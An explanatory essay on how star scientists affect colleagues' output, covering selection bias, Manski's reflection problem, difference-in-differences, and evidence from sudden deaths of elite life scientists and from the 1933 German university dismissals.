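# Peer effects and star scientists: evidence from natural experiments in the history of science

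## What can a star scientist do for nearby colleagues and students?

A peer effect in science is a change in one researcher's output caused by the presence, quality or behaviour of other researchers. Sociologists were writing about the influence of eminent scientists on their juniors by the 1960s. Economists have since tried to measure this influence, often using natural experiments, in which an event such as a sudden death, a political purge or a wave of emigration changes who works with whom for reasons outside the researchers' control.

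Peer effects matter in practice to anyone planning a research institute. For example, the planners of an institute for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, might want to know whether junior researchers produce more beside senior ones than they would have elsewhere, and how much more. Much of the relevant evidence comes from older fields such as biomedicine, physics, chemistry and mathematics, and understanding it requires some technical terms.

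### Stars, spillovers and co-location

A star scientist is a researcher at the very top of the field in output or recognition. Economists study stars partly because scientific output is so uneven. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, report that over three decades the top 1% of Polish scientists accounted for about 10% of the country's research output, and the top 10% for about half. If any scientists affect the work of people near them, stars should. Economists can also reconstruct stars' careers from the obituaries, prize citations and long CVs they leave behind.

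Studies share no common threshold for who counts as a star. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How stars matter*, count an evolutionary biologist as a star in any year when citations to their past papers put them above the 90th percentile of the field. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, start from American life scientists who meet at least one of seven criteria, including heavy research funding, heavy citation, membership of the National Academy of Sciences and early-career prizes. This group contains 10,349 people, roughly 5% of the relevant labour market. Most stars in these studies are not Nobel laureates.

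A knowledge spillover is useful knowledge that passes from one researcher to another without the recipient paying full price for it. Agarwal, Audretsch and Sarkar (2010) consider the missing payment critical to the concept. Breschi and Lissoni (2001) complain that many studies stretch the term to cover any local flow of knowledge, including knowledge that somebody bought or that colleagues agreed to share. The distinction matters for policy because a star who advises a company for a fee has already been paid, so the company's gain is not an argument for a subsidy.

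Co-location means working at the same site, which can be a desk, a building, a university or a city. Agrawal and colleagues use "department" to mean everyone at a university who publishes in evolutionary biology, including people with formal posts in chemistry, statistics or computer science, so two members of the same department may work in different buildings and seldom meet.

### Six channels

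A star can affect other people's output in at least six ways, and some of them do harm.

Most obviously, a star scientist can pass on ideas. An experimenter who mentions over lunch that a technique fails at low temperatures may save a colleague six months of work. Azoulay and colleagues note that knowledge and technique often stay partly unwritten until long after a discovery and spread within close-knit research teams, which is one reason to expect that working near a star helps.

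The sociologist Merton's 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science* drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who typically said they had acquired their sense of which problems matter during their training. One recalled a chemist who steered him towards important questions and away from work that merely improved accuracy. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked as young men under other laureates. However, famous laboratories can pick the most promising applicants, so some of those 34 might have excelled anywhere.

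Stars may also lead others to work harder or set higher standards for themselves. Merton repeats Seymour Benzer's story that Max Delbrück wrote to Benzer's wife, asking her to tell Benzer to stop writing so many papers, and that Benzer did stop. A junior researcher who works harder because the person at the next desk works hard experiences a peer effect without a knowledge spillover, so Azoulay and colleagues distinguish the two.

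A star can attract recruits. A doctoral student with two offers may choose the university where the star teaches, and a good young professor may then choose it because of its students. The university gains from both recruits even if the star never speaks to them.

A star can also help through connections and reputation. A senior scientist may know who sits on a grant panel, have the goodwill of a journal editor, or introduce two people who go on to work together. Reputation alone can get work accepted. Merton recounts that a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. A grant won through connections helps a junior researcher as much as one won through a better idea, but it does much less for science as a whole,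 because the money would probably have gone to somebody else's research. Azoulay and colleagues give this as their main reason for trying to tell the channels apart.

Competition works against the other five. A star who arrives with a large group may solve the problem that a colleague had planned to spend three years on, or take the only vacant post. Borjas and Doran (2014), in *Which Peers Matter*, set out a simple model of the contest between spillovers and scarcity. Suppose that the number of mathematicians grows by a proportion *m*, and that the stock of ideas grows in step with it. Let φ be the percentage by which mathematical output rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1%, and let *s* be the share of output that depends on resources such as faculty posts and computing. In the simplest version of the model, while those resources stay fixed, the extra output that one more mathematician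 brings changes by

(φ − *s*) × *m*.

With invented values of 0.2 for φ and 0.3 for *s*, a 10% influx of mathematicians lowers that extra output by 1%. If universities add posts and journals add pages in proportion to the influx, the scarcity term disappears and the change becomes φ × *m*, a gain of 2%. So the same newcomers can hurt their colleagues in the short run and help them later.

In this model, a single estimate of the peer effect is hard to interpret. An economist who compares output before and after a star's arrival measures the combined effect of all the channels. A result near zero could mean that the star had no effect, or that a large benefit and a large harm cancelled out.

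### Same place, same topic, joint papers

Two scientists can be close because they work in the same place, work on the same topic, or write papers together. Everyday talk about "working near" somebody doesn't distinguish between these. A number theorist and a specialist in fluid equations may share a corridor for twenty years without exchanging a useful idea, and two coauthors may live on different continents.

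Borjas and Doran measure each kind of closeness separately for Soviet mathematicians. For place, they use the last institution where a mathematician worked before 1990. For topic, they compare a mathematician's mix of fields with the fields of those who later emigrated, using the 63 fields into which American Mathematical Society staff sort publications. For joint papers, they use records of who had written together before the Soviet Union collapsed.

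Azoulay and colleagues use a finer measure of topic. The PubMed database tags biomedical articles with subject headings from a dictionary of about 25,000 terms, and they use the overlap between two scientists' headings, excluding joint papers, to estimate how close their interests are. Their data also show that most of the collaborators in their sample were neither neighbours of the star nor partners in a current project. Only a little over 12% of the collaborations linked people who were co-located when the star died, and on average more than nine years had passed since the last joint paper.

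The channels probably depend on different kinds of closeness. An idea is most useful to somebody who works on a related topic, while effort seems more likely to spread between people who see each other every day. Scientists can compete for a discovery with people anywhere in the world, but their rivals for a vacant post are often in the same building. Evidence about coauthors therefore may not apply to office neighbours. A shared building guarantees only physical closeness, unless whoever runs it also chooses people with related interests or gets them to write together.

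### Students, established colleagues and the institution

The results also depend on whose output an economist counts. Students have the most to learn and depend heavily on their supervisors, so training and introductions may matter a lot to them. Established colleagues already have skills, reputations and often their own laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues study faculty members and warn that their estimates concern influence between laboratories rather than mentorship. Only about 8% of the collaborators in their sample had trained under the star. Findings about professors may therefore be a poor guide to effects on doctoral students, and vice versa.

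An institution can gain from hiring a star even if none of its existing scientists becomes more productive. In the sample of Agrawal and colleagues, stars average 15.3 citation-weighted publications a year (papers counted according to the citations they receive), and other scientists average 2.4. A department of ten ordinary members would therefore produce 24 a year. If their output stayed the same, hiring one star would raise the total to 39.3 and output per head from 2.4 to about 3.6, an increase of nearly 50%.

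For this reason Agrawal and colleagues leave the arriving star's own publications out of most of their calculations. They also separate incumbents, meaning researchers already in the department when the star arrives, from people who join afterwards. If the newcomers are better than the department's earlier recruits, they too raise its average without any change in the incumbents. A dean might welcome that, but a national funder has less reason to, since the newcomers would have done research somewhere else.

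A star's effect on incumbents can also depend on their research topic. Agrawal and colleagues model a department with a fixed number of vacancies and two research topics. A star in one topic makes the department more attractive to everyone, but especially to people in that topic, so hiring shifts towards it. Incumbents who work on the star's topic benefit from both the star and the new hires. Those who work on the other topic may get better colleagues but fewer of them, so in the model they could end up better or worse off.

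### Counting scientific output

All of this requires a way to measure what scientists produce. The usual measures are papers, citation-weighted publications, patents and careers, but each misses something that could make a peer effect appear where there is none or hide a real one.

A simple count of papers gives a breakthrough and a minor note equal weight, so by that measure Delbrück's advice to Benzer was harmful. Counts can also leave unclear who did the work. Physics Today's *Fewer than 1% of scientists publish yearly* (2014) describes an analysis by John Ioannidis and colleagues of papers from 1996 to 2011. Fewer than 1% of scientists published every year in that period, but they appeared as authors on 41% of all papers. Ioannidis suggested that many of them might be heads of laboratories, who receive coauthor credit for several projects at once.

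Weighting publications by citations gives some indication of their influence. Agrawal and colleagues start with 15,256 articles from four society journals in evolutionary biology and collect the roughly 150,000 articles they cite. They weight each cited article by the number of citations it received from the four journals within five years of publication. This method includes papers that evolutionary biologists used from other journals, such as *Nature*, but misses influence that took longer than five years or fell outside the field.

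In their main results, Azoulay and colleagues weight each paper by its journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the average article in that journal. But few articles are cited at the average rate. In the journals that *Science deserves to be judged by its contents, not by its wrapping* uses as illustrations, the less-cited half of the articles received only about 20% of the citations. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add results based on citations to individual articles.

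Another weakness of citations, which matters particularly for research on stars, is that they reflect fame as well as quality. Merton gave the name "Matthew effect" to the tendency of eminent scientists to receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he put it on, the student would get too little credit. A junior researcher who writes with a star may therefore collect more citations without having done better science.

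Large teams also complicate the count. According to Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021), the most-cited 1% of authors in the natural, health and agricultural sciences received 21% of citations in 2015, up from 14% in 2000, and bigger teams may partly explain the increase. Nielsen and Andersen, who tracked the rise, calculated it both with full credit for every author of an article and with the article's score divided by the number of authors. The choice can also affect estimates of a peer effect. If two people who used to write separately begin to put both names on everything, full counting doubles each person's measured output.

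Patents are closer to practical use, and the earlier patents they cite give some indication of where an invention came from. But according to the Indiana Business Research Center's *Knowledge Creation and Innovation in the Hoosier State*, only a small fraction of research output is patented, and very basic research is especially likely to be missing. Patents are therefore much better suited to studying biotechnology firms than pure mathematicians.

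Careers are the natural measure for students, because many have published little when their training ends. An economist can check whether they finished the doctorate, found an academic post or became full professors. But a hiring committee may respond to a famous supervisor's letter as much as to the candidate's work, so success in the job market reflects both what the student learned and the supervisor's influence. Records also tend to cover people who stayed in academia. Azoulay and colleagues could identify a star's former trainees only if they later obtained full-time faculty posts in the United States. Students who went into industry or gave up research are missing from the data, however much the star taught them.

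## Why is it not enough to compare scientists who have strong and weak colleagues?

Comparing scientists in strong departments with scientists in weak ones is not enough to show peer effects, because good departments tend to hire good people. Waldinger (2008) observes in *Peer Effects in Science* that highly productive scientists often work alongside other productive scientists, but they would do so even if colleagues had no effect on one another.

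### Selection, shared causes and mismeasured peers

Two hypothetical departments, North and South, have three scientists each. North admits people who would write 6, 5 and 4 papers a year anywhere, and South admits people who would write 3, 2 and 1. Nobody influences anybody else, so South's best scientist would still write 3 papers a year if she moved to North. But an economist who fits a straight line to each scientist's output against the average output of the other two members of the same department will find that one extra paper per colleague is associated with about 0.8 extra papers of one's own.

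Able researchers choose able colleagues and are chosen by them. This selection produces a correlation between a scientist's output and the quality of her colleagues even if there is no peer effect. Comparing each scientist with her own earlier record removes fixed differences in talent, but Waldinger points out that departments can also be on different trends. A rising department may hire people whose best work is about to appear, and their output would have grown wherever they went.

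Colleagues also share circumstances. Suppose North opens a new laboratory and all three of its scientists begin to write one more paper a year. Each scientist's output then rises along with her colleagues', and an economist who doesn't know about the laboratory may credit the colleagues. The economist Joshua Angrist gives an example from medicine in *The Perils of Peer Effects* (2013; published in *Labour Economics* in 2014). Christakis and Fowler had found that obesity was strongly correlated among friends and relatives, and suggested that it spread through social networks. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher then found strong correlations between friends in acne, headaches and height. Since friends don't affect each other's height, something other than social influence must produce at least some of these correlations.

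It is also hard to know who a scientist's peers are. They may be three people on her floor, or someone abroad she writes to. If an economist counts everyone in the department, the irrelevant colleagues can bring the estimate of a real effect close to zero.

Errors in measuring a scientist's own ability can make a peer effect appear where none exists. A few years of publications measure talent only roughly, because they also depend on luck. Much of the luck cancels out in a department's average, so the average contains information about each member's talent that her own record lacks. Angrist demonstrated the problem with American census data on the wages of white men in their forties. Among men with the same schooling, an extra year of average schooling in their state was associated with wages about 2.9% higher. When Angrist added random errors to the schooling records, the figure rose to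 4.6%, even though the men and their neighbours were the same.

### The reflection problem

Suppose an economist knows who the peers are, has measured everyone's abilities correctly and has ruled out shared causes. She still faces what Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the reflection problem: it is hard to tell whether a group's behaviour affects a member or merely reflects traits that the members share. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously and trying to work out which causes the other to move.

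Charles Manski separates three reasons why members of a group behave alike. With an endogenous effect, a scientist publishes more because her colleagues publish more, perhaps because she wants to keep up with them. With a contextual effect, she publishes more because of what her colleagues are like. For example, well-trained colleagues may give good comments on her drafts even in years when they publish nothing. Correlated effects are similarities that come from selection or from shared circumstances, such as working in the same laboratory, without any influence between colleagues.

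The usual model puts these into one equation:

y_i = a + b·ȳ + c·x_i + d·x̄ + e_i

Here y_i is the number of papers that scientist i writes in a year, x_i is her training, ȳ and x̄ are her department's average output and training, and e_i is chance. The constant is *a*, the effect of her own training is *c*, the endogenous effect is *b* and the contextual effect is *d*. We assume that *b* lies between 0 and 1.

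The trouble is that ȳ contains everybody's output, including hers. To see what follows, average both sides over a department large enough for chance to cancel out:

ȳ = a + b·ȳ + (c + d)·x̄

Collecting the ȳ terms gives

ȳ = [a + (c + d)·x̄] / (1 − b)

and putting this back into the original equation gives

y_i = a/(1 − b) + c·x_i + [(bc + d)/(1 − b)]·x̄ + e_i

An economist can estimate *c* from how output varies with a scientist's own training. She can estimate only the combination (bc + d)/(1 − b) from how output varies with the department's average training, so she can't determine *b* and *d* separately.

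If *b* = 0.5, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0, colleagues matter only through their output, and the combination is 0.5/0.5 = 1. If *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, colleagues matter only through their training, and the combination is again 1. When *a* is 0, a scientist with 3 units of training in a department that averages 4 should write 3 + 4 = 7 papers in both cases. The two sets of values fit the same data equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

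The difference matters because only *b* creates feedback. Suppose a funder gives every member of a department a technician, who directly adds one paper a year to each scientist's output and leaves training unchanged. If *b* is 0, everybody writes one more paper a year. If *b* is 0.5, everybody responds to their colleagues' extra paper by writing another half, then responds to that half by writing another quarter, and so on until the gain reaches 2 papers. In general, the direct gain is multiplied by 1/(1 − *b*). If only half the members get technicians and *b* is 0.5, those with technicians gain 1.5 papers and those without gain 0.5. Manski makes the same point about schools, where tutoring some pupils would help the rest only if pupils respond to one another's achievement.

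For hiring decisions, however, the reflection problem may matter less than selection. If better-trained recruits raise a department's average training by one unit, its existing members gain one paper each under either set of values. A dean can therefore use the combined number to judge whether the recruits would help existing members, as long as it isn't the result of selection or shared causes.

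The equation also implies that total output is the same however scientists are distributed, so gathering good ones in one place brings no overall gain. Output depends linearly on the department's average, so whatever one department gains by recruiting a star, the star's old department loses. To argue for concentration, an economist needs a model in which some people gain more from good colleagues than others do, or in which each additional good colleague adds more than the last. Such models may well be closer to the truth. *Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025) quotes Bruce Sacerdote's 2014 review, which said that the linear model is often "not a good description of the world", but that economists had not agreed on a replacement.

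One way round the reflection problem is to assume that *d* is 0 and solve for *b*. But Manski (1991), in an early version of *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that even this fails if average characteristics are the same in every group, because there are then no differences to compare. Another way is to use the colleagues of a scientist's colleagues. If Anna works with Ben, and Ben works with Clara, whom Anna never meets, then Clara's training should affect Anna only through Ben, which gives economists the missing information. This is impossible in a department where everybody works with everybody, because nobody is in Clara's position. Canen and Chadha (2026), in *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model*, find that the method works best when people have a moderate number of links, and can fail when they have very few or very many.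 When they reanalysed a study of alliances and enmities in the Second Congo War, allowing for this weakness, the range of plausible effects became much wider and included zero.

### Correlations that arithmetic produces

Angrist argues that many supposed peer effects follow from arithmetic and would appear even if people did not influence one another. He is more sceptical than economists who think better methods might solve the reflection problem.

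His simplest case is a regression (a fitted straight line) of each person's outcome on the average for the group. The slope is always exactly 1, because the members' average is the group's average. In North and South, for example, members average 5 papers where the department averages 5, and 2 where it averages 2. Leaving each scientist out of her own department's average lowers the slope to the 0.8 calculated above, but that number measures only how alike the members of a department are, whatever the reason.

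Angrist illustrates this with 1,589 first-year students at Dartmouth College, which assigned roommates at random among students with similar housing preferences, so selection should not be a problem. Students whose roommate's grade average was one point higher had grades about 0.11 points higher on average. But when Angrist used the roommate's SAT score, from a test that students take before they meet, the effect was almost exactly zero, although students' own SAT scores predicted their grades well. He concludes that the correlation in grades probably came from things that roommates shared. That seems likely, though a roommate's study habits could also matter without showing up in a test score.

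In *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy*, Carrell, Sacerdote and West used estimates of peer effects at the United States Air Force Academy to design groups meant to help the weakest new students. They placed half the entering students in these groups, and the weakest students did worse than similar students outside them. Carrell and colleagues found that students in the designed groups had split into separate circles, so the weak students may have had little contact with the strong ones. Angrist suspects instead that the original estimates were spurious. Either way, planners of a research institute should be wary of using correlations to decide whom to seat together.

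Angrist recommends designs that separate the people under study from the peers who might influence them. In the Moving to Opportunity experiment, a lottery offered families housing vouchers for use in neighbourhoods with little poverty. Researchers followed the families and used data on the neighbours only to describe where the families had moved. They found no evidence that the new neighbours improved the families' labour market results. A study of a Boston busing programme likewise excluded the children who were bused to suburban schools and looked only at their new classmates.

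He also favours designs that vary the share of a group that gets help. In a French experiment, researchers offered job-search assistance to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of eligible people, chosen at random, in each of 235 local labour markets. They could then see how job seekers without assistance fared when more people around them had it. Some did worse, presumably because others took the jobs.

Angrist concludes that studies with strong designs have found few important peer effects. Most of his examples concern schools, neighbourhoods and job seekers, and scientists may have more to learn from one another than neighbours do. But given his argument, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims a large effect.

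### What a natural experiment adds

Researchers can't realistically assign Nobel laureates to universities at random, so the best substitute is usually a natural experiment, such as a star's sudden death or the dismissals from German universities in 1933. Economists mostly analyse such events in two ways, which they can also combine.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose that output per head falls from 5 papers to 4 in departments that lose a star, and from 3 to 2.5 in departments that don't. The estimated effect of the loss is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5 papers. Stars tend to work in good departments, but it doesn't matter that the affected departments were better to begin with, because the method compares changes in output.

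The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which economists call parallel trends. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2023), add that the event must have no effect before it happens. If a star has been ill for years, collaborators may already have found new partners before the death, and the measured loss will be too small. The event must also not affect the comparison group. If a dead star's grants go to rival departments in that group and raise their output, the measured loss will be too large.

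Economists often check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years. This check is useful, but Roth and colleagues warn that it often misses real differences in trend, so finding no difference is only weak evidence that there is none. They also stress that the method estimates the average effect on those who experienced the event. Losing a star may affect an elite department differently from an ordinary one.

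Economists use an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation, to isolate the part of a cause that is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. Waldinger's instrument was the German dismissals. He used them to predict how many colleagues each remaining scientist had and how good those colleagues were, then related the scientist's publications to the predictions. A new laboratory might attract better colleagues and raise everyone's output, but it shouldn't affect predictions based on whom the government expelled. As a made-up example, if the dismissals lowered colleagues' average output by 2 papers and the remaining scientists' own output by 0.5, the estimated peer effect would be 0.5/2 = 0.25 papers for each paper by the average colleague.

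The dismissals can be used to measure peer effects only if they changed the peer group substantially, which they did, and if they affected the remaining scientists' output only by changing their peers, which is harder to defend. Scientists in a depleted department may have had to teach more, which would make the loss of peers seem more harmful than it was. They may also have worked harder in the hope of winning a vacant professorship, or given up after losing a powerful supporter. Waldinger checked part of this and found that scientists in departments with more dismissals were neither more nor less likely to hold a chair afterwards, which makes a large change in incentives less likely but doesn't rule it out.

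Scientists could also respond to the dismissals by moving. Those who left a depleted department for a better one would have chosen their new colleagues, which would have reintroduced selection bias. Waldinger therefore classified scientists by the department where they worked at the beginning of 1933, even if they later moved.

### When events happen at different dates

The German dismissals happened almost all at once. Stars die in different years, and this creates a problem that economists long overlooked. Suppose that losing a star costs a collaborator one paper a year at first and two papers a year later on, as joint projects run out. Two groups of collaborators each start at 10 papers, and their stars die a year apart:

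| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star dies at the start of year 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Star dies at the start of year 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Between years 2 and 3, the collaborators whose star has just died fall from 10 papers to 9. The comparison group falls from 9 to 8 because it is still suffering from the earlier death of its own star. Since both groups fall by one paper, an economist who compares them wrongly concludes that the recent death had no effect.

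Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, showed that the standard regression mixes comparisons like this with sound ones. Of 93 difference-in-differences papers that five economics journals published in 2014 and 2015, half involved events at different dates. When he reanalysed a study of American divorce reform, the standard method suggested that the reforms led to about 3 fewer suicides per million women, but the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5 fewer. According to Roth and colleagues, the estimate can even have the opposite sign to every individual effect. The problem goes away if the effect is immediate and constant, but the effect of losing a collaborator probably isn't. The newer methods compare affected people only with people who have not yet experienced the event or never do.

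### Channels, losses and gains

Even a convincing natural experiment usually measures only the total effect of a person's departure, with all the channels combined. Economists can look for clues about the channels by checking, for example, whether collaborators who worked on the star's own topic lose more. But these collaborators may also share the star's funders and journals, so the clues are seldom decisive. Manski thinks that evidence of an endogenous effect is of little use for policy until we know how the effect works. That is perhaps too strict for a university deciding whether to keep a star, since the university would lose the total effect whatever the channel. But an institute that hopes to reproduce the effect with different people does need to know the channel.

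The effect of losing a star also doesn't show how much colleagues would gain from the arrival of one. A scientist who has learned a technique from a star still knows it after the star dies, so her output may barely fall even if the star once raised it a great deal. But a death can also leave projects unfinished and students without a supervisor, and an arrival does no equivalent harm. The loss may therefore be smaller or larger than the gain. The German dismissals don't settle the matter either, because the average quality of colleagues rose in some departments only when the government expelled people with below-average records, and those departments gained no new colleagues.

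## What do collaborators lose when a star scientist dies?

When an outstanding life scientist dies suddenly, the star's former coauthors publish about 8% less than they otherwise would have, and their output doesn't recover. Azoulay and colleagues found this by following the coauthors of 112 stars. Other economists have since studied deaths in similar ways, but they disagree about which coauthors lose most and whether those coauthors write fewer papers or only less influential ones.

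### 112 sudden deaths

Azoulay and colleagues picked those in their pool of 10,349 elite life scientists who died between 1979 and 2003, were no older than 67 and were still active in research. That left 248 people. They then looked up the causes of death, mostly in obituaries, and dropped 136 scientists whose colleagues could have expected the death, usually because the scientist had cancer. Heart attacks were the most common cause among the remaining 112, but there were also plane crashes, scuba-diving accidents and murders. The average star died at 57, after publishing about 140 papers.

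To find the coauthors, they matched the names on the stars' papers to a register of 230,000 faculty members at American medical schools and kept only names that matched a single person. Jeffrey Isner, a pioneer of gene therapy, had 355 matches, of which 177 were unambiguous. This produced 5,267 coauthors, an average of 47 per star. Most had loose ties to the star, and at least half had written only one paper with them.

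Azoulay and colleagues also looked for a match for each bereaved coauthor among the coauthors of surviving stars. Matched coauthors had to fall in the same narrow categories for when they earned their degrees, how much they had published, how often and how recently they had written with their star, and how heavily cited that star was. The researchers found matches for 5,064 of the 5,267 bereaved coauthors, and the two groups' output followed similar paths before the death.

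They then fitted this equation to yearly data from 1975 to 2006:

E[y_jt] = exp[β₀ + β₁·D_it + f(a_jt) + δ_t + γ_ij]

Here y_jt is the output of coauthor j in year t, with each paper weighted by its journal's impact factor. D_it is 0 through the year star i dies and 1 afterward. f(a_jt) allows for the usual rise and fall of output over a career, δ_t for anything that affects everybody in a given year, and γ_ij for permanent differences between coauthor–star pairs. The exponential makes the effect proportional, so for the same β₁ a prolific scientist loses more papers than an occasional author. To turn β₁ into a percentage change, we calculate exp(β₁) − 1.

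The estimate of β₁ was −0.086, a fall of 8.2%. With a standard error of 0.025, the loss could plausibly be between about 4% and 13%. Part of the loss is papers the star would have co-written. When Azoulay and colleagues excluded every paper with the star's name on it, the loss was 5.3%. They summarise the decline as 5% to 8% in the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010.

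For any one coauthor this is a modest loss. A separate linear estimate puts it at about 1.5 impact-weighted publications a year, against an average of 19, which is equivalent to one paper every two years in a journal with an impact factor of 3. But a star has many coauthors. If 47 people each lose 5.3% of their output, the total is what two and a half of them would have produced. (This counts some papers twice, because the coauthors also write with one another.)

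### How far to trust the estimate

Azoulay and colleagues tested their method by inventing dates of death for the stars in the comparison group. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, as it should be. When they looked at the 136 stars whose deaths colleagues could have foreseen, they found that coauthors' total output fell by only 3.7%, and their output without the star didn't fall at all. This is what we would expect if coauthors had found new partners in advance.

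The figure depends somewhat on the sample. In an earlier draft, which UC San Diego described in a news item, the loss was 5 to 10% across 8,220 coauthors. In the later version, coauthors of stars who died at 60 or younger lost 10.7%. Coauthors of stars who died at 75 or older lost 5.0%, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but we would expect a smaller loss when older stars die if coauthors lose what an active star would still have contributed.

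Because the stars died in different years, coauthors bereaved earlier can distort the comparison. Azoulay and colleagues recognised that this would make a loss that grows over time look too small. Their matched comparison group reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the regression still compares bereaved coauthors with each other. The true loss may therefore be somewhat larger than 8%.

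The loss seems to grow over time. It became statistically distinguishable from zero only three or four years after the death, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of recovery in the fifteen years they plotted. Their data end in 2006, so only deaths up to 1991 contribute to the last of those years. Grief would more likely have caused a sharp early fall and then a recovery. Azoulay and colleagues suggest two reasons for the delay: coauthors can draw on the star's last ideas for a while, and they may not feel the star's absence until they next apply for a grant, since grants typically last three to five years.

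Coauthors' output of highly cited papers also fell after a star died. Azoulay and colleagues had citation counts for individual articles by 2,852 of the bereaved and comparison scientists, all of whom belonged to the elite pool themselves. In this group, the bereaved published 6.6% fewer papers overall, 10% fewer in the most-cited 5% for the year of publication, and 15% fewer in the most-cited 1%. They also won about 9% fewer research grants, although that estimate is less certain.

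### What disappeared with the star

Azoulay and colleagues next asked which coauthors lost more. If stars matter because they help people get grants, for example, the coauthors of well-connected stars should lose the most. Each row of this table compares one group of coauthors with the rest. The numbers are differences in β₁, so a negative number means a larger loss. As a rule of thumb, a difference should be about twice its standard error before we take it seriously.

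| Group of coauthors | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote with the star in the last three years | −0.022 | 0.038 |
| Star had recently sat on a grant review panel | +0.042 | 0.064 |
| Star in the top quarter for grant funding | −0.026 | 0.050 |
| Star in the top quarter for citations | −0.082 | 0.047 |
| Former trainee of the star | +0.056 | 0.069 |
| Top quarter for overlap in topic | −0.115 | 0.059 |
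| Same institution as the star | +0.042 | 0.043 |

People who had recently worked with the star didn't lose clearly more than other collaborators. They should have if the overall result came from teams losing a skill they couldn't replace, since a group whose only statistician dies may struggle to finish its papers. Those who had written ten or more papers with the star even seem to have increased their other work by about 6%, though this estimate is imprecise. They probably found new partners, which made up for part of what they lost.

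The table offers little support for another possible explanation, that stars gave their coauthors access to money. Coauthors of the best-funded stars lost about as much as others, while coauthors of the most-cited stars seem to have lost more. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the quality of a star's ideas mattered more than the size of the star's grants. I put less weight on the result for review panels, because only about five of the 112 stars had sat on one in the previous five years. Azoulay and colleagues also had no measure of a star's influence over journal editors, which they acknowledge could still matter.

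Former trainees lost no more than other coauthors, but the margin of error includes an extra loss of nearly 8%. More importantly, we can learn almost nothing about mentoring from this result, because these trainees were already professors when the star died, and Azoulay and colleagues excluded any who had received their degrees less than five years earlier.

Topic overlap made the largest difference in the table. Azoulay and colleagues measured it as the share of a coauthor's subject headings that also appeared on the star's papers. They illustrate the method with Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally, rival hormone researchers who shared a Nobel Prize in 1977. In the five years up to the prize, Guillemin's papers had 220 different headings, and 147 of these also appeared on Schally's, so Guillemin's overlap with Schally was 0.67. Schally worked on a wider range of subjects, with 534 headings,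 so his overlap with Guillemin was 0.28.

Coauthors in the top quarter for overlap with the star's research topic lost about 17% of their output after the star's death, and the rest lost about 6%. The difference is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. (The paper's text gives the extra loss as 12.2%, but the coefficient in its table implies 10.9%. The higher figure appears to come from an error in converting the coefficient to a percentage.) When Azoulay and colleagues divided coauthors into four groups by overlap, losses were larger in the groups closer to the star's topic, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell the groups apart.

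Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as the loss of a source of ideas for an "invisible college", the informal community of researchers who work on the same problems. Some personal contact may be necessary to benefit from it. In the life sciences, the first and last authors of a paper usually have the most responsibility for it, so two people who only ever appear in the middle of the list may barely know each other. Coauthors linked to the star only in this way had no net loss. But the estimate is based on about 7.5% of the sample, and it weakened once they accounted for how often and how recently the pair had written together.

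### Location and the coauthor's career

Working at the same institution as the star made no detectable difference. The roughly 12% of coauthors who worked there when the star died lost about 5%, and those elsewhere lost about 9%. The margin of error rules out local coauthors losing much more than an extra 4%, which is fairly good evidence that losing a local collaborator was not much worse than losing a distant one.

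It is much weaker evidence that working side by side has no value. Azoulay and colleagues point out that their estimate combines several effects. Local coauthors may lose useful conversations and a powerful ally in disputes over laboratory space, but the university may also compensate them, perhaps by hiring a replacement. These losses and gains could cancel out. The sample also includes only people who had written with the star, so it leaves out colleagues who benefited only from talking to the star.

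The size of the loss depended more on the coauthor's own career. It was largest for those who had finished their training most recently and shrank steadily with career age, which Azoulay and colleagues count from the highest degree. For coauthors more than 25 years past that degree, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Coauthors with no other elite collaborator lost 15%. The most distinguished coauthors, such as members of the National Academy of Sciences, had no detectable loss. Having a major grant of one's own did not visibly reduce the loss.

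The people most at risk were younger professors who relied on one star. Established scientists may have been able to find ideas elsewhere, or they may have had less to learn in the first place. Science as a whole may lose less than these coauthors do, since researchers outside the star's circle could expand into the field.

### Productive stars and helpful ones

Azoulay and colleagues chose their stars mainly for their output, funding and recognition. Alexander Oettl of Georgia Tech argued that this misses part of what makes a scientist valuable to colleagues. He studied the coauthors of 149 immunologists who died, and classified the immunologists by helpfulness as well as productivity. He measured helpfulness using the acknowledgements in journal articles, where authors thank people who contributed without becoming coauthors.

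Oettl found that after a very helpful scientist died, coauthors wrote as many papers as before, but their quality fell. He found no effect on coauthors when the scientist had been highly productive but not especially helpful. In Georgia Tech's account of the study, he suggests that such a death may even free up coauthors' time. Deaths had a larger effect when the scientist had offered comments, criticism or advice on experiments and manuscripts.

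Acknowledgements are an imperfect measure of help, because authors may thank a powerful colleague out of prudence. Some of what looks like helpfulness could therefore be influence. The result for comments and criticism makes me doubt that this is the whole explanation, because a grant or a favour from an editor doesn't usually come as advice on an experiment.

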